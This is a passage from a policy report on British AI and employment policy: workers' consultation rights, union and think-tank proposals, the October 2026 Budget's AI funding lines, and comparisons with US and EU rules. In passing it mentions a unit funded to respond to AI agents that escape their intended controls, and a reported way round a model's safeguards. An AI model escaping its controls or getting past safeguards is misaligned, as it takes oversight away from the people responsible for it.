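Because there are 20 redundancies, the insurer must consult elected representatives for at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect, and try to reach agreement on avoiding dismissals or reducing their number. This is the staff's strongest collective right. If the insurer fails to consult, a tribunal can award each affected worker up to 180 days' pay. For handlers earning £500 a week, that would be about £12,900 each, or £257,000 altogether.

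The right to collective consultation depends heavily on how many people the employer makes redundant. An insurer that cut 19 posts would have no duty to consult collectively, and neither would one that waited for 20 people to leave and did not replace them. When the wholesaler makes one of his five clerks redundant, he cuts a fifth of his team, but she has no right to collective consultation. He should still consult her individually and choose between the clerks fairly.

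Even where consultation is compulsory, it often comes too late to influence the choice of technology. The insurer's staff can argue for fewer redundancies in the autumn, but they had no equivalent right in January, when the insurer could still have bought different software or planned retraining.

### Three proposals for stronger rights

The TUC mainly wants negotiations to happen earlier, and in its 2026 submission to the Business and Trade Committee it asked for statutory bargaining rights to cover new technology and AI. At present, when a union wins recognition through the statutory procedure, the employer must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. Under the TUC's proposal, a union at the insurer could also negotiate over what the software measures, whether managers may use the scores for discipline, and what happens to people whose work the software takes over.

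This would help workers who have a union. But Adam Cantwell-Corn of the TUC told the Business and Trade Committee that collective bargaining covers only 13% of Britain's private sector, compared with 88% of workers in Sweden. The TUC therefore also wants ministers to explore bargaining across whole sectors, which could set common terms for insurers where no union has members. In companies with more than 250 employees, the TUC would reserve a third of board seats for directors elected by workers.

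The TUC has also drafted an AI and Employment Bill. It would require employers to assess the effects of workplace AI and keep people in charge of high-risk decisions, and it would give workers stronger rights over their data. An assessment could have revealed the problem with typing speed before the software flagged anyone.

Cantwell-Corn went further on gig work and called for a ban on algorithms that offer drivers different pay for the same job. The TUC cites Oxford University research which found that Uber drivers' hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19 after the company introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. Few of these drivers would benefit from a right reserved for employees.

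The Institute for the Future of Work, which hosted the Pissarides Review, puts more emphasis on designing work well. Its co-founder Anna Thomas told MPs that there was a gap between the Employment Rights Act and data protection law. She suggested a broad law based on principles, which would require firms to share information and consult people throughout the development and use of AI, with more specific guidance for each sector. For example, the developer of an insurer's claims software might have to tell the insurer about known weaknesses, and the insurer would have to consult its claims handlers before installing the software and again when it changed their jobs.

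In 2021, a parliamentary group for which IFOW acts as secretariat had proposed a more detailed measure, the Accountability for Algorithms Act. It would have given workers a right to be involved in the design and use of algorithms at work, according to SCL's *All Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work issues report*. Burges Salmon adds that unions would have had a separate right to be consulted on high-risk tools, and that regulators could have suspended a tool's use. The power to suspend a tool would give the flagged handler some protection even if she could not afford to bring a case.

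The Joint Committee on Human Rights starts from harms such as software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wants people to know "when AI is being used in the decisions that affect" them (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Under the committee's proposed general AI bill, the insurer would have to tell the handler about the software, and a single regulator could investigate both the insurer and the developer. The committee also proposes a ban on inferring emotions, which would stop the software from marking her down for sounding bored.

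The human rights proposals would be the most useful to someone treated unfairly because of software. Only the TUC's bargaining right would give staff real leverage over a system that was lawful and accurate but made their jobs unnecessary.

### The employers' objections

Employers already have to follow equality, data protection, health and safety and dismissal law when they monitor staff. A new duty would add another process that partly repeats the privacy assessment. Baroness Lane-Fox told MPs that Britain should first make better use of the rules it has. She described imagining a small business owner on her shoulder saying "don't make us do more stuff".

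The direct cost of talking to staff need not be high. Two hours consulting his five clerks would cost the wholesaler about £140 in their wages. Uncertainty about the rules would probably bother him more. He might pay a lawyer several times that amount to find out whether his invoice software counted as AI, what he had to disclose and how long he had to wait.

Repeated software updates create a further problem, which the UK government describes in *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation document on workplace monitoring. Existing consultation rules mostly suit single events, such as a round of redundancies, but software suppliers add features continually. A duty to consult over every change could leave an insurer in almost permanent talks. A duty that applied only to major purchases would be easier to follow, but the insurer could then buy a harmless system and later switch on disciplinary scoring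 without consultation.

### Does consultation help firms adopt AI?

The unions reply that involving workers speeds up successful adoption. Claims handlers know which cases need a long phone call, so they can tell the insurer when a score is measuring the wrong thing. Workers who trust their employer are less likely to avoid a system or hide how they use AI. Cantwell-Corn told MPs that 80% of workers surveyed by the Communication Workers Union had never been told their employer was using AI.

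He gave Ford as an example of what managers can miss. He said the company replaced experienced engineers with an AI quality-control system, found the system was not good enough and rehired 300 of the engineers, but then used them to train the machines and let them go again. Workers who have heard such a story may reasonably want a promise about their jobs before they share what they know.

Carl-Benedikt Frey gave MPs better evidence, telling them that productivity during the computer revolution tended to be highest in relatively decentralised firms, where junior staff could make decisions, and that similar firms are now adopting AI faster. People doing the work are well placed to discover what a new tool is good for. However, this mainly supports giving staff freedom to experiment, which an employer could deny them even while regularly consulting a formal committee.

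Cantwell-Corn also pointed to Denmark, which he said had the highest AI adoption among comparable countries. Strong unions may have helped, but so may good management, digital public services or generous support for people between jobs. That support may make Danish workers more willing to accept new software, because they would lose less income if they were laid off.

Research on staff engagement has a similar weakness. The consultation document cites Gallup's finding that business units in the top half for engagement have more than double the chance of success of those in the bottom half. But successful businesses may find it easier to keep their staff happy, and being engaged is not the same as having consultation rights. In eight case studies of responsible AI use, IFOW found some good practice but no organisation that had involved workers at every stage.

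The evidence therefore supports the view that involving workers is good management, especially where they know things their managers don't. It does not show that a legal duty would make British firms adopt AI faster. Ministers could test this by applying a duty first to firms with at least 250 employees, then comparing firms just above that size with firms just below it. They should also check how firms use AI, because Frey warned MPs that adoption rates matter less than what people do with the technology.

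### What ministers have offered

Labour's Plan to Make Work Pay promised that employers would have to consult and negotiate, with a view to reaching agreement, before introducing surveillance technology. In June 2026, *Conditions of Employment* (Dearden, 2026) repeated the commitment to workers' voice and promised a public consultation. When that consultation opened on 8 July, the duty to negotiate had become one of three options. Ministers also said that "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome" if the evidence did not show a clear problem.

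The consultation closed on 30 September and covered England, Wales and Scotland. The three options would affect the insurer quite differently if it installed its software without explaining it to staff.

- **Guidance** would show the insurer what good practice looks like, with examples for different industries. Staff would gain no new remedy if it took no notice.
- **A statutory code of practice** would matter if a worker won another claim, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination. A tribunal could then increase her compensation by up to 25% if the insurer had unreasonably ignored the code. An award of £10,000 could rise to £12,500, but a worker who had no such claim would get nothing.
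- **A duty to consult and negotiate** would let staff bring a case about the failure to consult itself. Depending on the design, a tribunal might award compensation or suspend the software until proper talks had taken place. The insurer would not necessarily need their agreement before going ahead.

A code would be quicker to introduce, because the duty would need a new Act of Parliament, but it would do much less. Good employers would follow it, but others would face consequences only after harming someone able and willing to sue. That is a particularly weak deterrent for platforms whose drivers cannot claim unfair dismissal.

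Ministers' other main offer is recognition for employers who use AI well. The Cabinet Office's *Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize* (2026) lists uses that raise productivity, give workers new abilities, create jobs or put workers' voices "at the centre" of adoption. Simon Johnson, who also chairs the AIEI, leads a judging panel that includes the union leader Mike Clancy and the insurance executive Milena Mondini.

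Businesses, charities and public bodies with at least five employees in Britain could enter a prize for worker-focused AI adoption, and workers and unions could nominate them. Nominations closed on 7 October. ICAEW's *Prize to recognise worker-focused AI adoption to continue despite government changes* (2026) reports that the judges will choose a shortlist of 50 and three winners. Business school professors will then write free case studies of the winners.

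These case studies could help employers who want to redesign jobs but do not know how. The nomination form included a question about what an organisation had done to involve its workers, but this was only one of several possible strengths, so a firm could presumably win for creating jobs without having negotiated with anyone. The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), a set of independent recommendations for important industries, similarly promises "a pro-worker approach" without giving workers a right to insist on one.

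Voluntary measures suit questions that have no single correct answer, such as how to train a junior clerk when software matches the invoices. They are a poor way to protect the handler with arthritis, whose employer is unlikely to adopt them. A sensible compromise would be a code for all employers and a legal duty on larger ones to consult workers when they use monitoring to decide discipline, pay or dismissal. This would spare the wholesaler most of the cost and cover the decisions that can harm individuals most.

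Even the strongest option in the consultation would leave a large gap, because it covers only technology that uses information about workers and their activities. A wholesaler who recorded his clerks at work to train an AI agent might have to consult them, but he would not have to if he bought a finished agent that matched invoices without monitoring anyone, even if he planned to cut two of the clerks' jobs.

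## What the October 2026 Budget paid for

John Healey's first Budget, on 28 October 2026, gave Andy Burnham's government its first chance to spend large sums on its AI policy. Security received by far the most new money, followed by British AI companies, with workers a distant third. The ranking looks different alongside what ministers had already promised.

### The twelve lines

Healey announced most of the package four days before the Budget, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that he added two more security items on Budget day. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) has the fullest list of the smaller sums.

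| Line | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | £100 million for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats; £65 million for tracking pathogens and developing medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | £120 million | More testing, research and work on technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
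| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25 million challenge fund for British firms |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting and responding to AI agents that escape their intended controls |
| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Protecting hospitals, schools and councils |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Investing in British AI companies, now including robotics and industrial AI |
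| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £60 million | Buying research and development from British AI start-ups |
| Local AI partnerships | £30 million | Joint work with mayoral authorities |
| AI Economics Institute (AIEI) | £23 million | Research on AI's effects on the economy and jobs |
| UK Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18 million | Chip-design skills |
| AI challenge prize | £15 million | A prize competition |
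| **Total** | **£685 million** | |

EconoTimes reports that the AIEI's funding covers three years but gives no period for the other lines. The package also includes a centre in Manchester to train government cyber and AI specialists, but no separate sum is given for it.

These are small amounts for a national budget. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) cites a forecast that Britain will pay an average of £14 billion a year more in debt interest than it expected in the spring, about 20 times the whole AI package. Healey had little room for large new programmes of any kind, which is one reason not to infer too much from the size of any single budget item.

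### Why ministers and newspapers gave different totals

Reuters and Sky News put the package at about £600 million. That matches the ten funding lines announced on 24 October, which total £621 million. EconoTimes added them up and noted that the government had not presented a total. The two lines from Budget day bring the sum to £685 million, at least £15 million less than the "more than £700m" Koopman reported.

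Funding for research on jobs may explain the gap. The Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and industry. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) lists this in addition to the AIEI's £23 million. Over three years, the funding would add £30 million and bring the package to £715 million, in line with Koopman's figure.

However, the £23 million and the £30 million could be the same money, and this seems the likelier explanation. The research the Treasury described is the AIEI's job, and £3 million in the first year followed by £10 million in each of the next two adds up to £23 million. The minister also cited only the £23 million in the November exchange between Fookes and Western, although another £30 million for research on jobs would have strengthened his answer.

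On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said the Budget provided "another £500 million" for tests of frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for the protection of hospitals, schools and councils. The six security lines total £479 million, which rounds to £500 million, but they include biosecurity, which the office did not mention. The lines that fit its description total £314 million.

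The Prime Minister's Office also said the money came on top of £200 million from the last spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put AISI's share of that review at £240 million, so the £200 million is either loosely rounded or measures something else. The Prime Minister's £500 million is separate from the maximum of £500 million that DSIT gave in January for the Sovereign AI Unit, which is for investment in companies.

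### The money by aim

| Aim | Lines | Total | Share of package | Multiple of the AIEI's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, including security | 6 | £479 million | 70% | 20.8 |
| Competitiveness | 5 | £183 million | 27% | 8.0 |
| Labour preparedness | 1 | £23 million | 3% | 1.0 |

Even without the two late additions, the security lines total £415 million, 18 times the AIEI's funding. AISI's increase alone is about five times what the AIEI received.

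The first row defines safety broadly. Only AISI and the National Agentic Security Unit, which together get £160 million, deal mainly with the behaviour of advanced AI systems. The other £319 million protects the country against hackers and diseases, which AI can make more dangerous but which are also threats without it. If only the £160 million is counted, the safety of frontier AI receives slightly less than competitiveness and seven times as much as research on jobs.

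The other £319 million is still a reasonable use of money, although better cyber defences in a hospital, for example, will not make OpenAI's next model more honest with its testers. Britain cannot recall an open-weight model that helps criminals find software flaws, so it needs systems that can withstand attacks. In the week before the Budget, Stan reports, a set of flaws called PHP2Shell forced government websites across Europe offline, and Kanishka Narayan told the BBC that AI had uncovered 500 previously unknown flaws in some public-sector systems.

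It is also hard to separate spending on competitiveness from spending on the other aims. The Cyber Shield's £25 million challenge fund supports British firms, so it could count as industrial policy. In August the government had launched a £100 million version of the procurement scheme (*£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). It is unclear whether the Budget's £60 million adds to that sum or pays for part of it. If it pays for part of it, the new money for competitiveness falls to £123 million.

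The chip academy and the local partnerships may help some people into work. Counting all the spending on both as labour preparedness would raise the labour total to £71 million and cut the ratio of security to labour spending from about 21 to under 7. That would be too generous, because the academy should help engineers and students, but a 45-year-old former invoice clerk is unlikely to retrain as a chip designer.

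The AIEI's £23 million pays only for measurement, one of the four instruments of labour preparedness. None of the twelve lines is specifically for retraining people whose jobs AI displaces, enforcing their rights at work or supporting their incomes.

### What the ratios leave out

The ratio of AISI's annual funding to the AIEI's depends on how long AISI's £120 million has to last. Over three years, AISI would receive £40 million a year against about £7.7 million for the AIEI, a ratio of about five to one. Over five years, it would receive £24 million a year and the ratio would fall to about three to one. Over two years, the ratio would rise to almost eight to one. The same uncertainty applies to every other line.

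Giving the AIEI as much as the biosecurity initiative would probably waste money, because the institute mostly needs economists and access to data. A biosecurity laboratory needs specialist buildings and equipment, and AISI must pay for computing power and compete with AI companies for staff. If each AIEI researcher costs £100,000 a year, including overheads, £7.7 million pays for 77 of them, which would be a large team for a new research body. Healey also plans to open the institute to cooperation with other G7 countries, so it may be able to share some of the work.

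The Department for Work and Pensions can pay someone who becomes unemployed without an announcement from the chancellor. If AI put 100,000 people out of work and each received jobseeker's allowance for six months, the state would automatically spend about £250 million, more than ten times the AIEI's new funding. Safety spending doesn't rise automatically, so if AISI needs more staff because models improve faster than expected, ministers have to find the money.

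A cyberattack that shut a wholesaler's systems for a month could put more clerks out of work than invoice software would. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could also interrupt their unemployment benefits, so better defences there would help people who lose work. Burnham said on 30 November that the speed and nature of a recent attack on DWP suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though the investigation was still under way.

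These points explain much of the gap between the laboratory and the research institute, but not why the package has no budget line for retraining. Existing benefits do little for someone who needs a long course, and the AI package did not change that.

### Adding labour programmes from outside the package

A fairer comparison would include spending that ministers announced before the Budget, both on programmes for workers and on safety. Adding AISI's £240 million from the spending review brings the total for safety and security to £719 million. The total for workers depends on how closely a programme has to relate to AI to be counted.

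| What counts as labour preparedness | Labour total | Safety and security total | Safety spending per £1 for labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AIEI, Budget money only | £23 million | £479 million | £20.80 |
| Adding TechLocal, the AI Skills Hub and the Early Careers Jobs Alliance | £74 million | £719 million | £9.70 |
| Adding the rest of TechFirst and three years of the Union Learning Fund | £279 million | £719 million | £2.60 |
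| Adding a tenth of the Jobs Guarantee's wage bill | £356 million | £719 million | £2.00 |
| Adding the whole of that wage bill | £1,052 million | £719 million | £0.70 |

The second row assumes that ministers spend the full amounts they have promised for three fairly small programmes: £27 million for tech jobs and courses, £4 million for the training website and £20 million to help employers redesign junior jobs. All three relate directly to AI or to the entry-level work it may replace.

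The third row is more doubtful. IT Brief UK describes TechFirst's £187 million as money for digital skills. Western cited the more than 400,000 young people receiving AI training through it as evidence that the government was acting on jobs. But most of the money is for university students, many of whom would have found good work anyway. The Union Learning Fund, at £15 million a year, can pay for courses unrelated to AI.

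The Jobs Guarantee rows need the most assumptions, because the government has not published a separate figure for the guarantee within its £2.5 billion youth programme. The estimate is based on all 90,000 places being filled for six months, at 25 hours a week and £13.21 an hour, which is the National Living Wage from April 2027 according to HM Treasury's Budget press release, *Budget 2026* (2026). Each place would then cost about £8,600 in wages, and all 90,000 would cost about £773 million. The estimate is too high for participants under 21, who have a lower minimum wage, but it leaves out administration and employers' other costs.

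No good evidence supports counting a tenth of the scheme, or any other share, because the government has not said how many places will involve AI. Counting the whole scheme would be hard to justify, since ministers designed it to address long-term youth unemployment and it would exist without AI. The British Chambers of Commerce (BCC, 2025) listed it among the previous year's Budget measures and discussed it as help for young people out of work and education. Counting all of it would, for consistency, also mean counting the ordinary budgets for cyber defence and public health, which would push the ratio back up.

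The second row therefore seems the best estimate of the effort directed specifically at AI. By that estimate, the government has promised roughly ten times as much for safety and security as for preparing workers. Anyone who thinks general digital skills are the right preparation could reasonably use the third row instead.

Earlier spending changes the position of competitiveness much more:

- The spending review provided £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which leaves £1.76 billion after AISI's share.
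- UKRI, the main public funder of research, has committed £1.6 billion to AI between 2026 and 2030.
- In June 2026 the government announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, as reported by Stan (2026), in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*.

These sums may overlap. If the largest sum includes all of the two smaller ones, public money for competitiveness comes to about £1.9 billion, including the Budget's £183 million. If none of them overlap, it is about £4.6 billion. Even the lower figure is well over twice the total for safety and security. However, some of UKRI's research, such as its work on explainable AI, could also make systems safer.

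The Budget's AI package gave the most money to safety, which had previously received much less than competitiveness. Preparation for changes in work had received even less than safety, and the package did little to help it catch up.

### The Treasury's defence

The Treasury argued that Britain would gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand attacks. It said greater security would give investors the confidence to build in Britain and encourage firms to adopt AI. The Treasury cited the OECD's estimates of AI's effect on productivity.

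MPs made a similar case in *Guardrails for growth*, and the OECD's figures still don't show how much of the gain depends on security. But the Treasury doesn't need a growth argument for most of these budget lines. A laboratory that detects a dangerous pathogen a few weeks earlier could be worth its £100 million even if no company adopted AI as a result.

Healey also promised an approach that "doesn't leave workers behind". The Treasury backed this with the £10 million a year for research, which it said would help government get people into jobs in future. Ministers can fairly say that they should fund the AIEI first, to find out which workers need help before spending hundreds of millions on them. But the promise to workers will remain largely unfunded until the research leads to further support.

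Narayan's defence was that Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The largest item in the package, the biosecurity laboratory, fits this argument poorly because it will draw on American technology. OpenAI is to give the laboratory £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits and technical support, so the American contribution could be worth twice the laboratory's public funding.

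Supplying credits probably costs the companies less than giving the stated value in cash. The credits are still valuable to researchers who need the best models. But AISI tests the same companies' models, and the government will find it harder to challenge a developer whose products one of its laboratories relies on. A supplier could also withdraw access, or the American government could delay it. The package would be more convincing as a plan for independence if the Treasury had explained how the laboratory would keep working if either happened.

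### Reactions to the package

Technology companies mostly welcomed the money and asked for guidance as well. *Autumn Budget 2026* (Callegari, 2026) collected reactions from entrepreneurs, investors and business leaders. Nik Kairinos, who runs RAIDS AI, was encouraged by the half a billion pounds for safety and security but wanted clear guidelines for businesses, including on how to keep records of what their AI does and how to oversee agents. Tarek Nseir of the consultancy Valliance also told City AM that firms needed clearer guidance.

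Their request is reasonable, and much cheaper than the programmes in the Budget. A wholesaler who wants to give an AI agent access to his payment system needs to know what checks to make and who pays if the agent sends money to the wrong supplier. A pathogen laboratory does not directly help him with this. The government intends to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches and on how to deal with insecure technology at its source, so he may wait some time for an answer.

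Other executives judged the Budget by what it did for their own part of the industry. Ritam Gandhi of Studio Graphene liked its support for founders and growing companies. Tony Kounnis of Face Int UK called the lack of money for facial recognition "a glaring oversight". But he accepted that the technology needed careful regulation because the public was concerned about how companies and the state use images of people's faces.

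Before the Budget, some technology bosses warned Healey that Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign technology giants unless it drew up a comprehensive strategy for sovereignty (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). The £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund is a modest response, adding 12% to the unit's original maximum of £500 million.

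Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, supported the emphasis on defence. He said AI had exposed weaknesses in the digital world and that "we need to padlock our systems".

Responses to the AI lines from unions, think tanks and opposition parties are much harder to find. The Budget was mainly about energy bills, fuel duty and housing, and £685 million was a small part of it. Earlier proposals from unions and think tanks suggest what they would find missing. The Trades Union Congress wanted bargaining rights over new technology, which would cost the Treasury little, and more investment in skills at work. IPPR wanted ministers to prepare support before job losses appeared in the statistics. The package met neither organisation's requests, though it funded research that might eventually show what support was needed.

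The next large funding decision will be the spending review, expected in 2027. The AIEI's funding lasts three years, so much of its research could appear after ministers have set the budgets for retraining and employment support. The AIEI would be most useful to ministers if it published early findings before the review, even uncertain ones.

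## The United States and the European Union

Before the spending review, British ministers could look at how two much larger economies have handled the same three aims. The United States has most of the leading AI companies but no comprehensive federal AI law, while the European Union has a detailed AI law but few leading companies. The contrast is less simple for workers, because support for people who lose their jobs depends mainly on systems that long predate ChatGPT.

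### What binds American developers

President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, contains more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). The plan opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". In December 2025, Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*).

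Three states have nonetheless passed similar frontier AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out their common terms. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report before they deploy a new model, and they must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

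| State | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Protects whistleblowers |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | Has no whistleblower provisions |
| Illinois | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Requires an independent audit every year |

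The penalties are light. In New York and Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford. None of the three states can refuse permission to release a model. CSIS notes that the strictest state proposals failed, including a Californian bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down.

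The US federal approach is formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order expressly disclaims any power to license models, according to Alston & Bird. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, tests models for security risks under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this testing to the Biden administration, which wanted to mirror safety institutes in Britain and the EU.

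The administration turned to compulsion about two weeks after the order. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that officials learned of a way round the safeguards in Anthropic's Fable 5 model and asked the company to withdraw it. When Anthropic refused, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it removed public access to both models worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider. Also in June, the White House persuaded OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted American organisations.

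These may be the delays that Liam Byrne raised with Kanishka Narayan on 8 July. They happened even though Britain had not passed the safety law that Jonathan Reynolds fears would put access at risk. Dean Ball, the Action Plan's main author, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

A federal law could replace this improvisation. In June two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that would require twice-yearly independent audits and incident reports, set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and suspend state laws on model development for three years. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, took up the proposals on audits and transparency in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven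 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress does not appear to have passed a frontier AI law since.

American industry depends more on private capital than on public money. Private investment in AI reached $109.1 billion in the United States in 2024, compared with $4.5 billion in Britain, which is about 24 times as much, or five times as much per person. The US government helps with faster permits, federal land and shared computers. The Energy Department is building nine supercomputers with technology companies, according to CSET (2025), and one of them, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. Narayan said he had negotiated the same number of GPUs for the whole of Britain.

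### The Action Plan's promises to workers

According to Seyfarth's summary, the plan included three main promises on jobs. The Department of Labor would set up a research hub on AI and work, existing education and training programmes would prioritise AI skills, and the department would pay for rapid retraining of people whose jobs AI displaced.

The U.S. Department of Labor had planned to open its AI Workforce Hub in January 2026 (*The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce*), but in late April an official was still promising it in "the coming months" (FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026)). By July the hub had a website and 41 founding partners, including Google, OpenAI, Walmart and the recruitment site Indeed, all of which had promised to share data or insights. The list in the department's *AI Workforce Hub* does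 not include any trade unions or ADP, the payroll company whose records provide the best American evidence on young workers. The hub does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

The department has mostly redirected money it already had to skills. In August 2025 it told states they could use existing workforce funds for AI literacy (U.S. Department of Labor, 2025), and in April 2026 it opened a website to help employers add AI to apprenticeships. Congress extended Pell Grants, the main federal grants for poorer students, to job courses as short as eight weeks from July 2026. These grants could help a displaced clerk more than an AI literacy guide would. But CSET describes American training as a patchwork with too little public funding. The promise of rapid retraining did not come with a large new fund.

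### Has Congress acted on AI layoffs?

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI's effects on work proposed in the year to mid-March 2026. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley, would require companies and federal agencies to share data on how AI affects their workforces, according to Urwin (2025), in *Is AI Actually Killing Jobs?*. Warner's later Workforce Transparency Act would make reporting voluntary, and American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists it as still in a Senate committee. A third bill would create a commission to report on jobs within seven months and recommend laws within 13 months (MeriTalk). The draft Great American AI Act would also change how employers manage layoffs and treat workers who raise concerns about AI, according to Fisher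 Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*.

None of these appears to have become law, so American employers have no federal duty to report that AI caused a layoff. Such a duty might not produce reliable figures. By October 2026 employers had blamed AI for 112,713 job cuts, but Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that labour data did not support the claim. A company may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising than that its sales are poor. Yet after New York added a box about automation to its official layoff notices in 2025, press reports almost a year later found that no company had ticked it. Employers' explanations evidently depend on who is asking, which is a further reason for the AIEI to link payrolls to the use of AI.

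Some Americans want workers to get help before the evidence is complete. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by Equitable Growth in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is not a reason to wait. On 2 December, a task force run by a think tank and Nvidia made 19 recommendations, including on labour data and support for workers, and called for action within one to two years (EconoTimes, *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*, 2026). Nvidia has an interest in public acceptance of AI, but the task force wants much faster action than Congress has managed recently.

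### What a displaced American receives

The main support is unemployment insurance, which each state runs under federal rules. In most states it pays roughly half of a worker's former wage, up to a ceiling, for up to 26 weeks. A worker there earning the British clerk's £500 a week would get about £250, more than two and a half times her jobseeker's allowance. Florida is much less generous, paying at most $275 a week (a little over £200) for as few as 12 weeks.

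Once unemployment insurance runs out, an adult without children can expect little regular cash support. The United States has no statutory redundancy pay, and federal law requires 60 days' notice only for large layoffs at employers with at least 100 staff. Losing a job can also mean losing health insurance. A worker can often keep her former employer's plan for 18 months, but usually has to pay the whole premium. For a single person, the premium averages almost $800 a month, over half of the clerk's benefit. Depending on her state and income, she might get public or subsidised cover instead.

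Federal law gives workers few specific rights over AI, but ordinary discrimination law applies. Lau and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge allowed most claims to proceed in a case alleging that Workday's screening software discriminated against job applicants. Some states go further. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal.

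### The EU's AI Act: models

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to produce technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Further duties apply to models that could cause "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model could do so if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and harms than any current American state law.

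The largest difference is enforcement. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model for evaluation and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal from the market. *Guardrails for growth* found these to be among the main powers Britain lacks. However, the Act does not generally require independent audits of these models, so Illinois is stricter on that point.

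Companies have sometimes held products back from Europe, which gives Reynolds's argument some support. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model there because of regulatory uncertainty, although the dispute was mainly about personal data, not the AI Act. But when the duties on general-purpose models began, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice and kept selling in Europe. Meta refused to sign but also stayed in the market. So far the evidence points to delays for some products, not a general withdrawal. This evidence is preliminary because the Commission has been able to fine these companies for only four months.

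### The EU's AI Act: hiring and management

The Act classes AI as high-risk when an employer uses it to filter job applications, judge performance, allocate tasks according to personal traits, or decide on promotion and dismissal. The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2027, partly because the technical standards that firms needed were not ready.

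If the insurer whose software flags a claims handler with arthritis for typing slowly were in France, then from December 2027 it would have to tell staff and their representatives before using the system. It would also need a trained person with the authority to overrule the flags, and would have to keep the system's records for at least six months. The handler could ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affected her. The software's supplier would have to check the data for bias and document how accurate the system was, which matters because the insurer probably could not check this itself.

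Two other provisions of the Act have applied since February 2025. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Firms also have a duty on AI literacy, which means making sure that staff who use AI understand it well enough for their work. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this duty and having governments encourage such training instead. The duty as first written set no minimum hours or test, so a short course like those in AI Skills Boost might have satisfied it.

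The Act's rights for workers cover software that judges people but not software that only takes over their tasks. The same is true of the rules on monitoring that Britain is considering. European workers may still have a say through national law. German works councils, for instance, can negotiate over equipment that monitors staff, and many European employers must consult staff about major changes to work.

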